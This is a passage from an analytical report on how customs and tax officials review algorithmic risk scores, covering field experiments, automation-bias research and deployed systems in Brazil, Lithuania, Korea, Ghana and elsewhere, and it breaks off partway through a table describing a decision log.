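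Human review of high-value decisions therefore needs protection against bribery as well as good information. An article on a World Bank blog draws a similar lesson from the trial, describing the revenue gains as small, especially where large taxes were due, and calling it "crucial" to get incentives right.

### Tax inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

The Madagascan inspectors had to act on cases that someone else had flagged. In Senegal, researchers tested whether an algorithm or inspectors were better at choosing which firms to audit. A risk-scoring algorithm selected about half of the tax administration's annual audit programme, and inspectors selected the other half in their usual way.

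The algorithm in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) was deliberately simple and added up weighted warning signs of two types. Discrepancies were conflicts between a firm's tax return and other records, such as reported sales too low for its imports. Anomalies were differences from similar firms, such as an unusually thin profit margin. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight because a thin margin may mean only that the firm had a bad year.

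The reported results have changed considerably. In 2022, working from incomplete data, Bachas and colleagues found similar evasion rates in the algorithm's audits and the inspectors' own. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer still reported similar amounts of evasion and added that the algorithm's audits were faster and took less labour. After the team digitised more records, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reported that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors' own. The World Bank version by Bachas and colleagues reports 47% less. It also reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, which were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures.

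World Bank reviewers Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. That rules out some errors, but it can't show which earlier data choices were right. The inspectors' advantage seems real in the latest versions, but its size is still uncertain.

Part of the gap may come from audits that never took place. If inspectors carried out 80% of their own cases and 63% of the algorithm's, and each audit found the same amount, the algorithm's list would yield 21% less. For the gap to reach 47%, each audit from the algorithm's list would also have to find about a third less. Inspectors knew which cases they had not chosen, so they may have put less effort into those. The International Growth Centre's article on AI in taxation (IGC) describes implementation as the main bottleneck in Senegal and adds that firms rated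 the algorithm's audits less favourably.

Bachas and colleagues say the results are consistent with inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and poor data. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have increased detected evasion only moderately.

### How far the tax evidence applies to customs

Poor data should be less of a problem in customs. The 2022 draft found that Senegal's algorithm was better than inspectors at finding firms with some evasion when other agencies had data on them, and worse when there was no such data. Those agencies had data on only about 28% of taxpayers. A customs model can compare almost any declaration with earlier shipments of similar goods, and in a country that has inspected widely, it can also learn from many past results.

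*Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, studies Italy, where tax records are much richer. It estimates that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. Because the estimate is based on past records, it assumes that auditors would pursue the algorithm's cases as hard as their own, which the Senegalese inspectors did not do.

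An accurate flag can also fail to produce a legally sound case. The IGC reports that a model in an Indian state accurately identified firms that existed only on paper, but enforcement did not necessarily increase, because the model's training labels matched legal violations only loosely. Customs faces the same difficulty when a model flags an implausible price but no officer can find a comparable sale.

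Another Senegalese experiment is closer to customs valuation because officials had to estimate what property was worth for tax. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that a full set of rules did better than a hybrid that left part of the judgement to officials. The researchers attribute the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge, not collusion. According to a World Bank blog, officials undervalued the property of the richest.

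So officials in both countries fell short where the most money was at stake, apparently for different reasons. An official who rarely sees a mansion may not know what one costs, and a customs officer could have the same problem with an industrial turbine. Lack of knowledge explains the Madagascan pattern less well, since those inspectors had the advised price in front of them.

### Following advice and following one's own opinion

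Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both mistakes with students on a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students usually followed them, even though the instruments showed the correct information.

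The missed alarms are the more worrying result for customs. An officer who gets a warning on every suspicious declaration may stop looking for fraud in the others, including those sent to the yellow channel for another reason, such as a missing licence.

Experiments on public-sector decisions have found less deference. In one experiment in the Netherlands, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence in the file. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

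A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last or apply to countries without such a scandal.

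These experiments compared an algorithm with a human adviser, so they cannot rule out that people trust both too much. The participants had one decision to make and no queue, while the students in the flight task had to watch several things at once. Automation bias is probably a greater danger for an officer with forty declarations waiting than for one with a single difficult file.

Dutch police officers also relied heavily on their own opinions. In *'Just like I thought'*, researchers showed officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed those that matched their professional intuition.

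Using intuition to decide when to override the system helps if the officer's intuition is good, because the officer will then reject bad advice. It is harmful if an experienced customs officer believes that small new trading companies cheat and old manufacturers don't. Such an officer would accept high risk scores for the new companies and override them for the manufacturers. The overrides would make the officer look attentive, even though the review made the system's errors worse. An administration therefore can't judge review by the override rate alone and needs to know whether the overrides were right.

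Newer AI tools write fluent answers, which may make their mistakes harder to notice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of them received answers with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73%, against 85% for the doctors who received correct answers. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice. But their training in AI was not enough to neutralise the errors. A customs officer who reads a persuasive but wrong argument for the 2% tariff code is in a similar position.

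### Rare targets on X-ray screens

Officers who look at cargo scans may also miss more illegal goods because most containers hold none. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group indicate that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, though they see no less well. That is reasonable if the only aim is to be right as often as possible, since "nothing there" is nearly always correct, but it is a bad response when a miss lets a weapon through and a false alarm wastes ten minutes. The group later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners, so it isn't limited to untrained volunteers.

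A good targeting model can reduce these misses. Suppose 50 of 10,000 containers hold contraband and officers look at every scan. At a 30% miss rate, they find 35. Now suppose a model selects 500 scans that include 45 of the 50, so that 9% of the images officers see show contraband. In Wolfe's experiment, volunteers missed 16% of targets when one image in ten had a target. At that rate, the officers would find about 38 while looking at a twentieth of the scans. No officer would see the scans of the other five containers, and the number missed this way would grow as smugglers learned what the model fails to select.

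Random reviews have the opposite problem, because officers who know a case came from the random sample expect to find nothing and may look less hard. In the earlier example of 500 random checks, the estimate of 2,500 missed frauds would rise to nearly 2,900 if officers caught only 70% of frauds instead of 80%. Nobody has measured this effect for invoices and tariff codes, which officers read one at a time instead of scanning for an object. An office can easily avoid the risk by mixing random cases with flagged ones and not telling officers which is which.

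### When a person and a program do better together

A review is worthwhile only if the officer and the program together make better decisions than the program would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 results. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

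On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. Malone told MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, that many people would have expected the combination to do much better than either alone.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, adding the AI usually produced a better result than either alone. In one task, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the AI did better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. An AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who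 are bad at it override good answers and accept poor ones.

In customs, then, the same review requirement can improve decisions about one kind of goods and worsen them for another. In the 2025 test of tariff classification described earlier, experts scored about twice as high as the best AI system, so an expert using such a tool might well do better than either alone. But once a program classifies ordinary footwear more accurately than the officers do, asking them to confirm each code could introduce errors. The office would then do better to send officers only the goods they still classify more accurately than the program, which is the aim of learning to defer.

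The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate current models, and most tasks gave participants little chance to do what an officer can do in a real review, such as telephone the broker or open the box. A reviewer who can obtain new facts may improve on a program that is better at reading the original file. The benchmark is also demanding. Where the law requires an official to decide, the relevant comparison is with an official who has no AI, and in the experiments people working with AI did considerably better than people working alone.

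### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that most of them give people a task that experiments show they do badly, which is noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it.

Green thinks policies that require human review can be worse than useless. An agency that could not otherwise justify a flawed system can adopt it by promising that an official will check the results. The promise reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the official who approved the output is blamed instead of those who bought or built the system. In customs, this would be the officer who had four minutes to review a declaration and approved a wrong code.

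He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to examine and reject that justification.

One reply to Green's argument is that unreliable review can still be useful. Madagascar's inspectors ignored much of the advice they received, but they still found more fraud and collected more tax with it. On the latest figures, Senegal's tax administration would have lost revenue by replacing its inspectors' judgement with the algorithm. Green's argument is strongest where the official adds no information and has no time to look for any.

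Defenders of oversight can also point out that it has purposes besides accuracy. A named official can hear an importer's explanation, give reasons and answer for the decision on appeal. This is a good argument for having an official decide whether to refuse an exemption, but a much weaker one for having one confirm thousands of green-channel releases that no trader will contest.

A more practical objection is that abolishing weak review may leave the flawed system in place with no review at all. Green answers that an agency without workable oversight should not be allowed to use the system. This is persuasive for a new exemption system but less so for risk scoring, because a customs service can't inspect everything and without it would have to go back to fixed rules or officers' hunches, which also produce errors.

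His proposal also needs adjusting for customs, because publishing a full account of a selection model would help smugglers. An administration could publish how well its officers perform on test cases and let an independent auditor see the rest. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is the most valuable part of the argument. An office can gather that evidence with fairly little effort by giving officers a few hundred past declarations with verified outcomes, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice, and counting how often they decide correctly.

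### Judging before seeing the advice

An officer who has already recorded a judgement can't simply adopt the program's judgement. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before using an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so officers may resist them too.

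Deciding first takes time. If it adds five minutes to a 20-minute review, the office with four officers completes 67 reviews a day instead of 84. Deciding first may also make officers more attached to their first opinion, which the police experiment suggests already influences them strongly.

Inspectors in Madagascar did better when they had prices and earlier shipments to work from, so an office should not hide that information. As a compromise, it could show the officer comparable sales immediately, but reveal the risk score and recommended decision only after the officer has entered a provisional value.

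### Planted test cases

Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop volunteers from missing rare targets, and most failed. Volunteers did miss fewer after a short burst of images in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. The improvement lasted for a while after targets became rare again. Customs could give X-ray operators a similar burst at the start of a shift and insert artificial images of contraband during the rest of the shift.

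Offices can also use planted cases to measure how often each officer catches false declarations. If an officer gets one planted false declaration every working day and catches 70% of them over 100 days, the office can estimate that officer's detection rate to within about nine percentage points. It can then use this estimate in the expected-loss rule instead of a guess.

Planted test declarations reveal inattention much better than corruption. They have no real importer who could offer a bribe, so a corrupt officer can catch every one and still let a friend's container through. The Madagascan monitoring message also suggests that measuring officers' performance changes little unless managers act on the results.

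### A second reviewer

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two officers judge independently. If each catches 70% of frauds and neither sees the other's verdict, together they catch up to 91%. If the second officer sees the first one's approval and catches only a fifth of the frauds the first missed, they catch 76% together.

Declarations A, B and C from the earlier example had expected losses from fraud of $800, $1,200 and $450, and a review costs $100 in officers' time. An independent second review would save another $168 on A, $252 on B and about $95 on C, so the savings exceed the cost for A and B, before counting any extra delay. With the deferential second officer, the savings fall to $48, $72 and $27, which are all below the cost of the review.

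Even the 91% is optimistic, because officers with the same training tend to miss the same things. None of the field experiments described here tested a second reviewer, so the case for one in customs rests on reasoning. That case is strongest for large sums, where Madagascar's inspectors corrected least and where an importer would have to bribe two people instead of one. The office should choose the second officer at random and protect the selection from tampering, since Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) found that insiders at Madagascar's main port had manipulated which inspector got which declaration.

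### Explanations

The experiments give little support to the many proposals for better oversight that rely on software explaining its output. Explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in the software's recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together when the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence.

The detailed comments in Madagascar did work, and they differed from a typical explanation. Software often explains a score by listing the features that contributed most to it, such as a new supplier, a high tariff rate and a certain port. An officer can't do much with that list except agree or disagree. A comment that cites a shipment of the same controllers at $60 gives the officer something to check and raise with the importer. If an office has to choose, it should pay for a tool that finds comparable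 shipments rather than one that describes the model's reasoning.

### Limits on workload

In Madagascar, Chalendard and colleagues took account of how many declarations each inspector handled in a month. They found that a heavier workload lengthened clearance times but had no clear effect on fraud findings or tax. Inspectors seem to have kept to their usual standard and let traders wait. This is only a partial test of the assumption, made in the earlier section on thresholds, that overloaded officers review faster and miss more, but it does not support it.

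This comparison covers ordinary variation in workload, and the inspectors already corrected only a fraction of undervaluation, so hurrying may not have been able to reduce their corrections much further. The service studied could also let its queue grow. Under the release deadlines in the new EU code, an officer may have to cut a review short, so a limit on cases per officer is likely to matter more. An office can find its own limit by varying the daily load and measuring how many planted cases its officers catch.

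## What deployed systems show

When customs services introduce a new system, they rarely compare officers who receive its advice with officers who don't, and most reported results come from the agency that built or bought the system. The division of work between software and officials is better documented, and it varies a great deal. A Brazilian officer can ignore the software's advice altogether, while critics say an officer in Ghana may depart from it only to charge the importer more.

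### Brazil puts a price on each inspection

Brazil's customs service has used SISAM, a machine-learning system it built itself, since August 2014. SISAM analyses every import declaration and estimates the probability of about 30 kinds of error for each item, including a wrong tariff code, a false origin and a missing licence. This description comes from *Brazil's new integrated risk management solutions* (Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho, 2018), written by two of the officials responsible for the system.

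SISAM then calculates the expected recovery from an inspection, in reais. *Inteligência Artificial no Sistema de Seleção Aduaneira por Aprendizado de Máquina* (Jambeiro Filho, 2015), a prize-winning paper by SISAM's developer, explains the method. If a tariff code might be wrong, SISAM estimates the probability of each alternative code, multiplies it by the extra tax that code would bring in, and adds up the results. This is the *p* × *L* of the expected-loss rule, without the officer's error rate or the cost of delay.

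Officials also assign a monetary value to errors that involve no tax. In Jambeiro Filho's illustration, a wrong code that affects neither tax nor licensing might count as R$1,000, so a 10% chance of one adds R$100 to the item's expected recovery. A cheap item can therefore reach the top of the list if it probably lacks an import licence.

A separate column shows the treasury's expected loss when a check might reveal that the importer has paid too much. The officer decides whether to correct such cases. If the scooter firm had mistakenly declared its controllers under the 10% code, this column could lead to a refund, but an officer whose managers count recovered revenue has little reason to open the file.

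SISAM explains in sentences why a declaration may be wrong. In one real case, an importer had declared an ultraviolet lamp as an instrument for physical or chemical analysis, and SISAM estimated a 44.85% chance that the code was wrong. According to the explanation, officers had checked this importer's goods under the suggested code three times and found the same mistake each time. An officer can look up those three cases, much as inspectors in Madagascar could look up the earlier shipments in their most useful comments. Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho report that officers resisted SISAM at first but changed their attitude when it began to provide explanations.

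In 2015, fixed rules picked declarations first. Officers then looked through those left in the green channel and could move a declaration to yellow, red or grey (the channel for suspected fraud) if they gave a written reason. SISAM did not assign channels itself, but Jambeiro Filho had built an automatic version, not yet in use, that would draw declarations by lottery and give those with a higher expected recovery a higher chance. The lottery was meant to stop importers from learning how to avoid detection by SISAM.

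Officers who did this work sometimes faced more than 10,000 items a day and rarely had time to redirect more than about 1% of them. An officer who divided seven hours equally among 10,000 items would have about 2.5 seconds for each, so the ranking largely determines which items officers read. Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero write in *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies* (2024) that all decisions made by Brazil's customs AI systems are reviewed. For goods that stay in the green channel, this may mean only that an officer had the chance to move them.

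### What the Brazilian figures measure

Jambeiro Filho tested SISAM on 624,517 items that officers had already checked and that were not in its training data. The table gives the share of each kind of error that officers would still have caught if they had checked only the items SISAM ranked highest.

| Share of items checked | Wrong tariff codes | Wrong origins | Licensing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
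| 1% | 22% | 25% | 51% |
| 5% | 52% | 52% | 63% |
| 10% | 66% | 75% | 71% |
| 20% | 81% | 86% | 93% |

An officer with a long declaration could save a lot of time by checking its items in this order. But the test included only goods from the yellow, red and grey channels, because nobody knew which green-channel declarations were false. It therefore can't show how well SISAM finds errors that both the fixed rules and the officers missed. SISAM is better at flagging wrong codes than at suggesting the correct ones. The correct code came first in its list of suggestions 40% of the time and was among the first five 65% of the time, so an officer who accepted the first suggestion would often be wrong.

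Results from live use look better still. In a sample of 7,201 declarations that officers moved out of the green channel in April and May 2015, customs recorded a correction in 61% of those sent to yellow, 75% of those sent to red and 85% of those sent to grey, compared with an average of 30% for declarations picked by the fixed rules. However, these percentages appear to cover all the redirected declarations, and officers cited SISAM as the reason for only 31.62% of them. Some corrections were also trivial, such as a change of the company's legal representative. Jambeiro Filho acknowledges this and credits the officers using the system, not the system alone. Customs could have measured SISAM's own contribution by hiding its analysis from randomly chosen officers for a few weeks.

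Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho state that officers base 30% of their decisions to check a transaction on SISAM, but this figure seems to refer to redirections, which are a minority of inspections. Among the declarations in a 2015 survey of officers, fixed rules had selected 80%, and officers had redirected 6% because of SISAM and 14% for other reasons.

In the same survey, officers reported 3,844 times that SISAM had helped them, and in about a third of these reports they said it had helped in every case. Customs did not record how often officers said it hadn't helped, so the survey can't show what share of officers found it useful.

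SISAM has since become better at learning from cases that officers missed at the border. Jambeiro Filho and colleagues explain that it now also uses infringement notices issued after release, expert reports and advance rulings. These sources reduce the selective-labels problem, though fraud that no officer ever detects is still missing from the data. An older feature excludes an importer's own unchecked declarations when SISAM assesses that importer, so that an error doesn't come to look normal through repetition.

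CLASSIF, a related tool, suggests tariff codes to traders. It gives a full eight-digit code only when the quality of the result is high and otherwise stops at four digits, a practical version of Chow's rule. The developers tried it on ten difficult products from a journal article. It gave a full code for six and was right each time. For three others, its suggestions included the correct four-digit code, and for the tenth it failed completely. The six correct answers are encouraging but weak evidence, since a tool that is wrong 30% of the time would get six in a row right about one time in eight.

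SISAM's explanations are written for officers, while one of the system's design aims was to keep importers from predicting what it would do. *El uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en la fiscalización tributaria*, by Cunha, Stamile and Grupenmacher, uses SISAM as a case study of opaque algorithms in tax administration.

### Thirty seconds per railway wagon

Lithuanian customs analysts check about 1,000 X-ray scans of trucks and trains a day when every border post is working, according to the WTO case study *Smarter Screening*. They get up to 30 minutes to check a train of about 60 wagons, or 30 seconds per wagon.

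Before Lithuania introduced its AI system, DIRVA, analysts spent part of their time matching each wagon to its customs documents by hand. A mistake could lead officers to open the wrong wagon and let a suspicious one pass. DIRVA now checks whether each image is usable, reads the wagon number, finds the declaration and looks for anomalies. It gives each wagon a percentage risk score, draws a box around any suspicious object and ranks the wagons by risk.

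An analyst always decides whether to rescan a wagon and whether officers should inspect it. Because DIRVA ranks the wagons, the analyst can divide the half-hour unevenly. If the analyst spends five seconds on each of the 50 lowest-ranked wagons, more than two and a half minutes remain for each of the other ten. But the analyst may then miss something the software overlooked among the 50, because five seconds is little time to look and people miss more targets when they expect to find none.

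DIRVA cost about €2.2 million, including tax and maintenance. At 1,000 images a day, that is about €6 per image in the first year, or €1.20 if the system lasts five years. Lithuania can check whether the system finds more contraband, because the database stores the algorithm's results and the analysts' actions, and customs adds the outcome of each physical inspection. If officers also opened a few low-ranked wagons at random, customs could estimate how much contraband the ranking misses.

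Indian customs uses an AI model to analyse X-ray images within its risk management system (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*). Brazil has tried Google's Gemini model on scans of small parcels and luggage, asking it questions such as whether a bag contains drugs. Jambeiro Filho and colleagues call the results promising but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

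### Korea clears low-risk goods automatically

South Korea's customs service has used AI to select imports for inspection since 2019, and the model now clears low-risk declarations automatically, according to Jeong (2025), a director of the service, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Risk Management of Korea Customs Service*.

The system first checks a declaration against selection criteria based on known risks, then applies inspection rates that depend on the firm's trusted-trader grade and compliance record. Officers inspect or audit the selected declarations, and the rest are exempt from both. The system selects declarations using a combination of fixed rules, AI, data mining and random selection, and inspection results go back into the system.

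Inspection rates based on compliance reward honest firms, but they also make a good record easier to keep. Suppose two firms each file 1,000 declarations a year, and 5% of each firm's declarations are false. Customs inspects 10% of the first firm's declarations and 1% of the second's. Officers can expect to find about five false declarations from the first firm. They inspect only ten from the second, and there is a 60% chance that all ten are clean. If they are, the second firm keeps its low inspection rate although it cheats as often as the first. Random selection helps only if it also covers firms with high grades.

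Korea also exempts large corporations from inspection if the system has selected them repeatedly. This is sensible if the earlier inspections found nothing, because it spares the corporations pointless delays. Jeong describes no similar relief for small firms, which probably find repeated delays harder to bear.

Jeong says that automatic clearance reduces officers' workload, but gives no figures for the reduction or for the frauds that AI selection finds or misses. Korea's experience therefore shows that a large trading country can run automatic clearance for years, but not how accurate it is.

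### Ghana's one-way override

In March 2026, Ghana made a valuation tool called Publican AI mandatory for all imports. A Cyprus-based firm developed it, and parliament approved its use, according to News Ghana's *Government Defends Ports AI as Trade Groups Set Deadline*. The tool compares declared values with international trade data and flags those that look too low.

The government says officers still make the decisions. A finance ministry source called Publican a "decision making assistance tool" in Graphic Online's *Freight forwarders, importers raise concern over Publican AI* (2026). The ministry said the tool had endorsed 75.3% of declarations since its launch and flagged the other 24.7%, and that it flagged only values below the global average.

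Critics describe a much narrower role for officers. According to the newspaper column *Publican AI and Customs Valuation* (Amoako-Mensah, 2026), a March directive made Publican's values the "primary basis" for valuation and barred officers from assessing duty below them. Paul Kobina Mensah, general secretary of the Ghana Institute of Freight Forwarders, said that officers had to adopt the higher of the tool's value and their own. He argued in GhanaWeb's *Review Publican AI system at the ports* (2026) that this violated section 68(3) of the Customs Act. Tech Labari's *Controversy Brewing at Ghana's Ports After Integration of a Controversial AI Platform* also describes the tool as the mandatory primary basis for valuation.

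If the critics are right about the directive, it would overcharge importers even if the tool were correct on average, because officers could correct estimates that are too low but not those that are too high. Suppose the true price of a controller is $50, the officer always gets it right, and the tool is equally likely to estimate $40 or $60. The officer uses $50 when the tool estimates $40 but has to use $60 when it estimates $60, so the average value is $55, or 10% too high. World trade rules also forbid customs to adopt the higher of two alternative values when it falls back on the most flexible valuation method.

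The ministry's reply that the tool flags only low values doesn't answer this objection, because many honest prices are below average, for instance when the importer buys in bulk. Flagging them is reasonable if an officer can then accept the importer's contract as proof. If the officer can't accept a value below the tool's figure, that figure is in effect a minimum price.

The time officers spend on each review also limits what they can check. According to the importers' association, the tool had analysed about 366,000 declarations by the summer, and about 24% of them needed further review. That is about 88,000 reviews, or close to 1,000 per working day if they all date from between the launch and mid-July. The finance ministry says that officers now settle classification and valuation in about five minutes, down from two hours. If officers work seven hours a day, 1,000 daily reviews would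 occupy nearly 290 of them at two hours each, but only 12 at five minutes each. In five minutes, an officer can compare a price with a list but has hardly any time to ask the importer for a contract and read it.

In March, a coalition of trade groups demanded that the government suspend the tool, publish its technical documents and commission an independent audit. Opposition has since weakened. The Association of Ghana Industries, a coalition member, backed the tool after officials explained and demonstrated it, according to Graphic Online's *AGI throws weight behind customs AI valuation system*. The Importers and Exporters Association of Ghana also supports it, provided it improves. The association's executive secretary said that identical goods used to be charged different duties depending on the officer, Nunoo (2026) reports in *Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m*.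 He added that assessments of similar consignments still fluctuate and that valuation disputes take too long, and he asked for an appeal process with deadlines.

### How much revenue Ghana gained

Officials have given very different figures for the tool's effect. The head of the revenue authority had said that pilot tests showed it could raise customs revenue by 40% to 45%, according to News Ghana. In July, the finance minister put the actual rise in monthly revenue at about 17% (Kwansah, 2026, *AI-powered customs reforms boost monthly revenue by 17%*). By September, the revenue authority was reporting an increase of about $100 million a month, or roughly 29%, over an earlier average of about $350 million. Its head credited this to administrative reforms as well as digital tools (Graphic Online, 2026, *AI boosts customs revenue by $100m monthly*). The authority also claims an extra GH¢1 billion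 for April (allAfrica, 2026, *Ghana*).

None of these figures has a comparison group. Revenue also changes with import volume, the exchange rate and the mix of goods, so some of the rise might have happened without the tool. Customs tried Publican at the port of Tema in February before extending it to the rest of the country. It could have compared that month's change in revenue at Tema with the change at other ports, though a single month would have given only a rough answer.

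The importers' association uses a different measure, taken from the *2026 Mid-Year Fiscal Policy Review* by Ghana's Ministry of Finance (2026). Between the pilot and 17 July, assessed collections were more than $300 million, or 17.5%, above what the importers' original declarations would have produced. This measure compares two values for the same goods, so it avoids the problem of changing trade volumes. But officers also raised declared values before Publican existed. If they used to add 10%, the tool itself would have added only about 7.5 percentage points. Assessed amounts may also be reduced on appeal.

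The association reports a 25.7% uplift for March, worth about $73 million. Together, the two sets of figures imply an uplift of only about 16% in the other months. Importers may have begun to declare higher values once they knew about the tool, in which case the falling uplift is a sign of success. Officials may instead have lowered the tool's values after complaints, or officers may have found ways around it. Customs could tell these explanations apart by checking whether declared prices for the same goods rose after March.

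In November, the customs division still had a GH¢14.35 billion revenue gap to close by the end of the year, according to a second allAfrica article cited as *Ghana* (2026). The gap is weak evidence against the tool, since a government can set a target too high. Higher revenue is also weak evidence in the tool's favour.

### Officers who do not know the importer

Pakistan has tried to prevent favouritism by hiding importers' identities from the customs officers who assess their goods. Under its faceless assessment scheme, which began in Karachi in December 2024, a central unit assigns declarations to officers. This makes it harder for an importer to find the right officer to bribe and for an officer to favour a friend.

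In 2025, customs' own post-clearance auditors reported that officers had let through undervalued and misdeclared goods under the scheme, and that the state had lost revenue as a result. The tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue, disputed the findings and defended the scheme.

Auditors find missed duty under any system, so finding it under faceless assessment doesn't show that anonymity caused it. Suppose auditors find errors in 10% of faceless declarations. If the rate was 5% under the old system, faceless assessment made things worse, and if it was 15%, it helped. Auditors must also select declarations the same way in both periods. If they pick the most suspicious cases from the new system and a random sample from the old one, the new system will look worse even if it isn't.

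Hiding an importer's name from the officer could still hide the fact that the firm has misdeclared the same goods before, and risk models rely heavily on such records. Customs can avoid this by showing officers the record without the name. SISAM's explanation for the ultraviolet lamp would have been just as useful to an officer who knew only that "this importer" had made the same mistake three times.

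India introduced faceless assessment in June 2020 for machinery and electrical goods at Bengaluru and Chennai, and extended it nationwide by the end of October. Its risk system selects declarations for assessment and sends them to officers, often at a different port from the goods. These officers work in groups that specialise in particular chapters of the tariff. This reduces the risk that someone who knows only textiles will assess a chemical shipment, though a determined importer can more easily identify a small specialist group.

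India's gradual rollout could have been a good test, because some ports and goods changed months before others. But it coincided with the first year of the pandemic, which disrupted trade and staffing differently from port to port, so any before-and-after figure from that period is suspect.

### The planned American "detective border"

The most ambitious plan is the AI-powered "detective border" that the White House trade office announced in August 2026 to detect illegal transshipment. In this practice, exporters send goods through a third country to hide their origin and avoid tariffs. According to Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026), the system will compare shipments with past routes, check whether the supposed producer has enough capacity, trace ownership links and analyse packaging and X-ray images.

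Some estimates of illegal transshipment come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Exiger, which sells supply-chain AI, put the value of goods illegally transshipped in the year to February 2026 at about $75 billion, the middle of its range, and estimated the lost tariffs at $19 billion to $34 billion. Fortune notes that it is unclear how much of the shift in supply chains is illicit. Many firms have lawfully moved production out of China, and their goods now also arrive by new routes from new suppliers.

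An anomaly detector will flag many honest firms. Suppose 1,000 consignments arrive by a new route and 100 of them are illegal. If the software flags 80 of the illegal ones and 20% of the 900 legal ones, 180 of its 260 flags are false alarms. Origin is also hard to settle from shipping data, because it depends on what happened in the factory. If a Vietnamese firm assembles scooters from Chinese parts, an official may need production records to decide whether the firm did enough work for the scooters to count as Vietnamese.

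The public plan does not say who decides whether to detain goods or charge a higher tariff. Fortune describes what the software will scan but mentions no rule about when an official must examine a flag before customs takes either step. Under the 2025 White House memorandum on agencies' use of AI, the system would probably need human oversight if its output were a principal basis for such decisions. A review that takes minutes would add little, because the official would see the same mismatch the software flagged and none of the factory's records.

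In 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under an emergency-powers law, US customs had to return very large sums to importers and used automated processing to do so. It is unclear whether any refund amount or anomaly triggered a manual check. There is a strong case for such a check, because money sent to the wrong account is hard to recover, while interest can compensate an honest importer for a few days' delay. Manually checking the largest refunds and those with recently changed bank details would delay few others.

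## What a decision log must contain and what auditors have found

Brazil's survey of officers who used SISAM did not record how often the system hadn't helped them. Such information is easy to record while officers are working on a case, but usually impossible to recover later.

A trader who appeals wants to know which facts and legal rule led to the decision, and whether anyone read the contract the trader sent in. An auditor wants to know whether the office followed its own rules, how the case reached a particular officer, and why that officer departed from the system's advice. The model's developers need the data the model had at the time, its prediction and what turned out to be true.

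An ordinary customs database often serves all of them badly because it holds only the latest version of a declaration. When an officer corrects a price, the new figure replaces the old one, as happened in the Nigerian data used to test DATE.

### One complete entry

In an invented example, an importer buys four laser cutting machines from a new supplier for $2 million, or $500,000 each. The system estimates that such machines normally cost $700,000 each, so at a 5% duty rate the state could be losing $40,000 in duty. An officer reviews the case and releases the goods.

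| Field | Log entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48,213, 2 March 2026, 09:14 | Whether someone has removed an entry or slipped one in later |
| Input data | The declaration as filed, the invoice and the supplier's history (no earlier orders) | What the system and the officer knew at the time |
| Model and rules | Price model 4.2, trained on results up to 31 December 2025; rule set 118 | Whether a bad score came from a fault that a later version has fixed |
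| Score | 12% chance of undervaluation; expected loss of $4,800 | Whether about 12% of the cases with this score are really false |
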